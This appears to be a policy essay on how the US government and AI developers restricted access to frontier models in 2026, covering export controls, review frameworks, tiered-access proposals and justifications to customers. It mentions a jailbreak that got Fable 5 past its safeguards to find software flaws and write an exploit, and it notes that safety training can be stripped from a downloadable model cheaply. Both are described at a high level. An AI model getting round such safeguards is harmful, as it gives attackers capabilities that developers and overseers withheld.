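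The department relied on export controls, which restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department demand a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

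Both grounds were open to challenge. A foreign customer of Fable 5 receives answers, not a copy of the model, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order.

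Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the government's concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials.

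Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If so, this jailbreak gave attackers no meaningful new capability. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. Officials may have worried less about these particular flaws than about what else the jailbreak method could get the model to do.

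Officials may also have feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it, according to a report mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). The report has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. But this fear would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's filters is no reason to take Mythos 5 from vetted partners, who already had the model without its cybersecurity filters.

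The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, allowing them and their foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

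Reassuring officials about the safeguards was key to lifting the controls, so the government had in effect applied a readiness condition (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on the release of later models and to report malicious activity (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). Ten days before the order, the president had signed a document that ruled out compulsory approval of this kind.

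### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day Lutnick exempted the Mythos partners. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. Quartz (2026) reports that about 20 partners took part.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear each customer, with OpenAI supplying names and officials giving feedback. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to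 extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

CAISI then evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman described a back and forth in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The administration approved a broad release, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The request may have delayed the release by less than 13 days, because OpenAI had already planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the launch.

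OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and no order compelled it. But the government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing a request might lead to an order.

### The framework for review before release

The government was already preparing a more regular process. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and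 the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. A draft from May had allowed 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Officials briefed companies on the finished framework on 4 August. Axios reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Models that anyone can download are exempt. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it.

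The limit on employees could slow a developer's research, since its staff might lose access to their best model for a month. But the order ties the review period to a planned release, so a developer might avoid it by keeping the model internal. The framework could therefore encourage developers to use a secret model to build its successor, which is the practice that worries Patel.

Fortune (2026) reports that the administration did not publish the framework, and that outsiders did not know its thresholds or who the trusted partners were. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September, although a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups had called for its release (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). One reason to keep the test questions secret is that developers could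 train their models to pass a published test. But publishing the time limits, the criteria for choosing partners and a route of appeal would not create this risk.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a separate voluntary accord with Trump. They promised to monitor themselves and to admit outside experts who could raise the alarm (Sanger, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, 2026). At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These deadlines concern how companies monitor their models, not who may use them. As of late November, bills in Congress to require evaluations before release had not become law (Tam, *United States*).

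### The case for public control

If a release goes wrong, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, which is the usual reason for not letting a company approve its own dangerous products. Sanger points out that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft, while AI companies need more permits for a data centre than for the models it will help to create. The same concern applies to restricted access. Anthropic decided which organisations would get a head start with Mythos Preview, and a hospital it left out could not appeal to anyone else. A government could also hold every developer to the same standard, so a careful company would not lose customers to a careless one.

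The companies accept part of this argument. While its models were suspended, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). OpenAI wanted Congress to set a single national standard, and Google proposed an independent body with industry support and federal oversight, according to the Chinese business press report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested a regulator modelled on the industry body that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body would have the necessary expertise, but the companies would have a significant say in the reviews meant to restrain them.

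All of this supports public rules more than it supports what officials did in June. A drug company knows what it has to show to win approval and can challenge a refusal. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan described the government's approach to AI as an informal or "backdoor" licensing regime, without published criteria or an appeal process. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House considered a model a security risk.

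### Delay, favouritism and foreign defenders

A 30-day review is short compared with the four to seven months by which downloadable models trailed closed ones in July, but it is a large part of the time between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a full review would have taken up 40% of that interval unless it ran alongside the company's own tests. Defenders would also have had to wait for the new model, although the framework's early access for trusted partners is meant to help some of them.

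The charge of favouritism is harder to judge. The government gave Anthropic an order but made a request to OpenAI. Anthropic was then in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation never before used against an American company, according to CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies*. Quartz reports that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company. One innocent explanation is that Fable 5 was already on sale when officials heard about the jailbreak, whereas they could still ask OpenAI to postpone a release. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether politics played a part, and a company that was treated unfairly would struggle to prove it.

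Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that firms that officials did not brief in August would have to decide whether to join a scheme without having seen its rules. Five Democratic senators also wrote to the White House to ask for its evaluation standards and the basis for the controls on Anthropic.

Foreign defenders fared worst. Anthropic had just extended Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, and the June order cut all of them off. When the government restored Mythos 5, it began with American organisations, and on 9 July only a narrow set of them had access. A national government answers to its own citizens, so it has less reason than a global company to consider the security of a hospital abroad. But cutting off foreign defenders can also make Americans less secure, because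 Americans use software that foreign organisations maintain.

The framework's exemption for downloadable models adds to the problem. Checking before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall them afterward.

### Tiers run by a regulator

In a paper dated September 2026, Toh and Jain propose a regulator-run scheme that sorts AI systems and their users into three tiers by purpose.

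| Tier | Purpose | Who may use it | Whether users can download the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
| AI for Exploration | Research, development and business use | Mostly registered users, with more checks as capability rises | Sometimes |
| Frontier AI | Work with the most serious consequences, such as defence or critical infrastructure | Vetted organisations, with every use logged | No |

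A regulator would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. Each rating points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest of them:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a developer offers a moderately capable model for education, but the model can start other agents and acquire resources by itself. Its declared use would put it in tier 1, its capability in tier 2 and its autonomy in tier 3. The highest tier applies, so only vetted organisations could use it. This rule stops a developer from getting a powerful system into a lower tier by declaring an educational use.

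Read literally, the proposal would also take Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra away from ordinary customers, which is stricter than anything the government did to OpenAI. Both models are at or near the frontier, which puts them in the top tier, and better safeguards can widen access within a tier but cannot move a system to a lower one. A regulator could avoid this outcome by treating the filtered configuration as a separate, less capable system. But it would then have to judge whether the filters were good enough, as developers do now.

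Other changes would be more welcome. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers under published criteria. They would also require access for outside auditors and testers in the upper two tiers, which would help researchers who complain that companies shut them out.

The proposal does not show that regulators would choose better than developers. Its central formula limits how broad access can be. The limit falls as capability, autonomy and possible harm increase, and rises with demonstrated safety. Toh and Jain give no values for the limit, describe their curves as "illustrative, not measured", and leave the acceptable level of risk to the regulator. Two regulators could therefore apply the formula correctly and reach opposite decisions about Mythos 5.

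The evidence they cite mostly concerns downloadable models. In one experiment, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing. This is a good reason not to publish the most capable models, but Anthropic and OpenAI already keep theirs on hosted servers. This evidence is irrelevant to whether a regulator would be faster, fairer or better at spotting a dishonest applicant.

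Toh and Jain acknowledge that their tiers would put capability in fewer hands, and that developers in some countries would publish powerful models anyway. The scheme also needs regulators that can run it and coordinate across borders. In August the US government had not put any single office in charge of its own reviews.

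## How a reserve tier is justified to customers

Few customers read system cards or follow export law. They learn from a launch announcement, a help page or a notice during a conversation why a model won't help them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made four main claims to customers who did not get the higher tier. The last quotation in the table comes from Anthropic's November product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

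| Claim | The company's words | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Anthropic: "could be misused to cause serious damage" | Outside testers get harmful help that cheaper tools do not give | Models anyone can download give the same help |
| The general tier is nearly as good for most work | Anthropic: "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5" | Similar results in both tiers, profession by profession | Some professions lose most of their work |
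| The restrictions are temporary | OpenAI: "more friction than we ultimately intend" | Filters block less harmless work over time | The same work is still blocked several models later |
| Approved users can apply | Anthropic: "Security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities" | Qualified applicants get in within a stated time | Qualified applicants wait indefinitely or cannot get in |

The first claim is well supported in cybersecurity, at least for exploits against complex software, because AISI and other outsiders have tested it. In biology, customers rely more on the company's own statements. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. That assessment is evidence that dangerous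 users exist, but it doesn't show how much the model would help them. A more direct test would compare biologists who have the model with similar biologists who don't.

### Whether the general tier is nearly as good

Anthropic claims that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performs like Mythos 5. The second part is true almost by definition, since the two are the same model and nothing has intervened. The claim therefore depends on the 95% figure, which is an average over all customers.

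An average like this can hide a heavy loss for a small group. Suppose a developer serves 10,000 sessions a week to three groups (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Sessions | Share that fall back | Sessions that fall back |
|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 9,700 | 2% | 194 |
| A security team | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| A biology team | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| All customers | 10,000 | 4.4% | 444 |

The developer can truthfully announce that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback, but the security team gets the full model in only one session out of five, and the biologists get it in one out of ten. The average can also improve without helping either team. If the developer halves the fallbacks for general users, the number of sessions with a fallback drops to 347, or about 3.5% of all sessions.

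Anthropic has not published fallback rates by profession, but its other statements suggest a similar pattern. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* warns people doing cybersecurity work to expect "high fallback rates" and does not recommend the model for professional biology.

Another weakness of counting sessions is that a quick question counts as much as a day's work. In Anthropic's apps, one flag can affect much more than one answer, because a conversation that has switched to an Opus model stays there until the user switches it back. Even then, the flagged request is still part of the conversation and may trigger the same switch again.

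Test results support the claim for general technical work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. On a scientific version of the test, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes this 0.7-point gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

Anthropic published cybersecurity and protein design scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2, so customers cannot compare the two models in the areas that matter most to specialists. The nearest substitute for Fable 5.2 is Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic tested without safeguards. It scored 82.6% at designing proteins that bind to a target, against 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, and 81.3% at rediscovering publicly catalogued software flaws, against 89.6%. These gaps are modest, which suggests that restrictions may limit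 blocked specialists more than any lack of model capability does. But the version of Opus 5.5 on general sale has safeguards, which would lower its scores by an unknown amount.

A more accurate claim would be that Fable is nearly as good as Mythos for writing, analysis and most programming, but much worse for building exploits or designing drugs. The help page comes close to this, and a biologist would learn more from it than from the 95% figure in the launch announcement.

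### How temporary the restrictions are

Anthropic told customers in June that it had made its safeguards stricter than ideal and hoped to narrow them as soon as possible. It set no deadline, so customers can't judge it by one, but its later changes to the safeguards are a fair test of that statement.

In August, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. The change mostly helped people who asked about symptoms, test results or schoolwork. It did little for a team designing drugs, because Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. In September, Anthropic reported that users of its coding tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this drop came from a rule change that let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them.

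These changes support the claim, but restrictions also tightened. The classifier that Anthropic added in July to satisfy the US government flagged more harmless coding requests. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than Fable 5, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin, so Fable 5.1's safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. OpenAI also tightened access when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Any one filter may be temporary, but customers should expect new ones when a stronger model is released.

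Access has also taken longer to arrive than Anthropic first suggested. In June, it wrote that some biomedical researchers could join its biology programme "in the coming weeks". In September, it announced the first participants and expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported in June that a broader security programme had no clear timeline. By November, security teams and life scientists could both apply, though an organisation that can apply is not necessarily eligible. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and a hospital in Spain could only register its interest.

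### What customers have to accept

False alarms can come from text the customer never wrote. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. An insurer that uploads a report on a cyberattack might lose access to the stronger model even if it never asked about hacking.

Customers also pay for some refusals. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before the model has written anything if they are flagged for biology, suspected distillation or work on frontier AI models. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it chose these categories because false alarms were rarest there. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. But a biologist whose request is wrongly flagged may pay for both the refusal and the answer from Opus, with a credit only for the extra cost of loading the conversation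 into the second model.

OpenAI's safeguards can also interrupt work already in progress. When the monitor that checks Astra for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, the task stops. A company that leaves an agent running overnight could find in the morning that a false alarm stopped it after an hour.

Anthropic's rule of keeping all traffic for 30 days worried business customers for a further reason. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the period matched the 30 days in the president's executive order, and concluded that safety monitoring and possible government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". The match proves little, since the order's 30 days is the time officials may have with a model before its release. But the retention itself was a real problem for customers,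 and in September Anthropic announced a system, developed with more than 100 of them, that keeps the data in storage the customer controls. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention at all. Keeping 30 days of everyone's data was therefore less essential than it had seemed in June, at least for eligible customers.

Dates have been uncertain at both companies. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic included it in most subscriptions for only one more week, and subscribers could use at most half their weekly limit on it. After that week, they needed extra credits. On 1 September OpenAI officials said Astra would arrive "soon" but would not be more specific, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. The release began two days later.

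### Astra's rollout and the June suspension

OpenAI opened Astra on 3 September to organisations in its Daybreak programme and promised it to paying customers within days. Subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, who were used to getting new models at launch, left many complaints on OpenAI employees' posts. "Pro used to mean day one access btw," one wrote, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report on the Italian site TuttoTech. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* had accurately described the model as "rolling out in phases to everyone", but gave no date for subscribers' access.

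Altman first asked for patience. He hoped people could use Astra that weekend but would not promise it. On 4 September he apologised for "the messy rollout". Sottiaux offered paying customers one reset of their usage limits for each day they went without the model, though *GPT-6 Astra* notes that he did not say which limits. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that all paying customers then got access.

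OpenAI did roughly what it had promised, and a few days' wait is a small loss compared with what biologists lost for months. But its justification for the wait was weak. OpenAI had explained why ordinary customers could not have Astra's advanced hacking skills, but those skills stayed restricted after subscribers got access. The danger of hacking therefore does not by itself explain why someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet had to wait longer than a security company.

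Businesses were affected more seriously in June, when the government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suddenly. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint Security said many organisations were now planning better than they ever had. A company that had relied on one model might combine frontier models with older and open-weight ones, or run some on its own machines. Joanna Chen, head of information security at the password company Dashlane, recommended isolating data in advance and building systems that let staff replace one model with another. She would keep passwords and encryption keys away from AI altogether.

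The advice comes from the experience of two security professionals rather than a survey, but it follows from how hosted models work. A customer can lose access to a hosted model through a government order, a new filter or a change of plan, and cannot keep a copy. Preparing for that loss costs money that isn't included in the developer's listed prices.

### The charge of marketing

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful the product is. In April 2026 Sam Altman accused Anthropic of exploiting this. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that restricting Mythos while warning about it was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people that a bomb was about to fall on them and then offering to sell them a bomb shelter "for $100 million".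 Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also reported the remark.

The comparison is wrong about who pays, at least at first, because Anthropic had pledged $100 million in credits to the organisations that used Mythos Preview. But free credits are also a common way to win customers, and partners who had built their security work around the model would later have to pay for it.

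Altman's company, OpenAI, was restricting models too. A week after the Mythos announcement, it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* compared this to OpenAI's claim in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release at once. On 7 May, about two weeks after the reports of Altman's remark, OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source familiar with the model said its abilities were roughly on par with those of Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In June an updated version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

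Altman could answer that the two restrictions differed. OpenAI sold the ordinary GPT-5.5 to everyone and held back only the permissive version, while Anthropic had held back the whole model. OpenAI also planned to admit far more people. Someone can believe a model is dangerous and still think a rival has given too few people access to it. But Altman cannot treat Anthropic's warning as proof of marketing, because OpenAI gave its own customers much the same warning.

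Capability tests can show whether a company's warning is true, but not why the company gave it, since a true warning can also help sales. Fable 5's release does not settle the question either. Anthropic went from saying that no safeguards were good enough to selling a public version in about two months. This could have happened because the danger was never serious, or because the danger was real and the safeguards improved quickly.

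Anthropic's emphasis has also changed with its interests. In April it stressed how far Mythos Preview surpassed other models. On 30 June, shortly before putting Fable 5 back on sale, it stressed that even its small Haiku model could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. The two statements are compatible, because the first concerned the model's most difficult work and the second a single jailbreak. But each helped the company at the time, so neither is much evidence of its motives. A developer would provide better evidence by choosing a set of tests in advance and publishing the results every time, including when they made its model look ordinary or its warnings overdone.

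For most customers, whether the warning is true matters more than why the company gave it. The company's motive becomes important where outsiders cannot check the warning, as in much of biology, because customers can then rely only on the company's credibility.

### Who gets protected first

Early access is valuable even to an honest company, so how it is distributed is a question of fairness. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the launch partners for Mythos Preview included some of the world's largest technology companies. Axios reported that other organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Lobbying favours organisations that already have contacts and staff to spare.

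The advantage may also be commercial. A security company with Mythos can find flaws that its competitors miss and sell that service to the competitors' customers. Anthropic and OpenAI then influence both which networks are safest and which security companies prosper.

Starting with large firms makes sense when many others use their software, since one repair by Microsoft protects millions of people. That reason does not apply to a bank that mainly wants to protect itself, and a small hospital still does not know when its own systems will get attention.

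Both companies have tried to spread the benefits. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic's June expansion brought the number of organisations with Mythos to about 200. OpenAI aimed from the start to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI still does some picking, because it has to reject some applicants, but an application open to everyone, with the same checks for all, is fairer than an invitation. In June OpenAI also extended its cyber partnerships to organisations in the EU and in seven countries, including Japan, Poland and South Korea, while the government's order kept Anthropic's foreign partners out.

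The other remedy is funding. OpenAI later committed $1 billion for essential services, much more than the credits and donations Anthropic offered in April. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic has since announced further grants for open-source projects, for patching flaws and for tools that other projects can reuse. These grants help people who may never qualify for Mythos. They also address the shortage of repairs, which wider access to a flaw-finding model would not address.

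Subsidies do not always give customers access to the withheld capability. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per research project, but researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models when it appeared, so the credits only made the weaker models cheaper for them.

The schemes through which security firms serve smaller clients reach many more organisations than direct access could, but they leave those clients dependent on a firm that the developer chose. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic was concentrating its expansion of Mythos on critical infrastructure organisations that meet strict security requirements. Such requirements are sensible, because an attacker could take over a badly protected customer's account, but they exclude some of the organisations that most need protection. Wider enrolment and subsidies have therefore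 made access less unequal, but the developer still decides who gets it.

### What a good justification must state

A developer should first state what it withholds, because people can only argue about a restriction they know exists. Anthropic failed to do this clearly in June with Fable 5's hidden limit on help with frontier AI development. Critics objected, and the day after the launch the company announced that it would make the limit visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it wrote in an apology quoted by Willison, who welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Fortune (2026) reported a more radical demand from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should be able to. Making the limit visible does not answer either objection.

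The developer should also state each of its reasons for withholding the capability separately. Fear of misuse, fear of copying and a shortage of chips require different evidence and will end at different times. If a company cites danger for every restriction, customers cannot tell whether better safeguards would get them access or whether they are waiting for more chips.

When justifying a reserve tier, a company should say who cannot use it. "Ordinary customers" is too vague if the rule also excludes foreign hospitals, or university laboratories that have passed their own safety reviews. Anthropic's statement in September that only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 was clear, though unwelcome to many applicants.

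Customers also need to know what would change the decision. OpenAI's "soon" and Anthropic's "as soon as possible" express intentions that no one can check. Naming a test result or a review date would be better, even if the company later had to explain a delay.

Finally, a customer who disagrees needs a way to appeal. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests through a feedback button and uses the reports to improve its filters. This may help future users, but it does not guarantee a decision for the person who complained. Someone who did not make the original decision should review the appeal and give an answer, with reasons, by a stated date.

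A full statement to a drug company that used Fable 5 in August could have been short. It could have said that Fable 5 would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, because Anthropic believed the model could help someone make a biological weapon and had no reliable way yet to tell such requests from honest research. It could have added that the restriction applied to every customer outside the biology access programme, including universities. Anthropic had already published the substance of both points. The rest of the statement, invented here for illustration, could have promised a review on 1 November, and a narrower restriction if outside testers found that a new classifier stopped weapons work while letting through nine out of ten ordinary drug-design requests. It could also have offered any company turned down for the programme a second reviewer on request and a written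 answer within ten working days.
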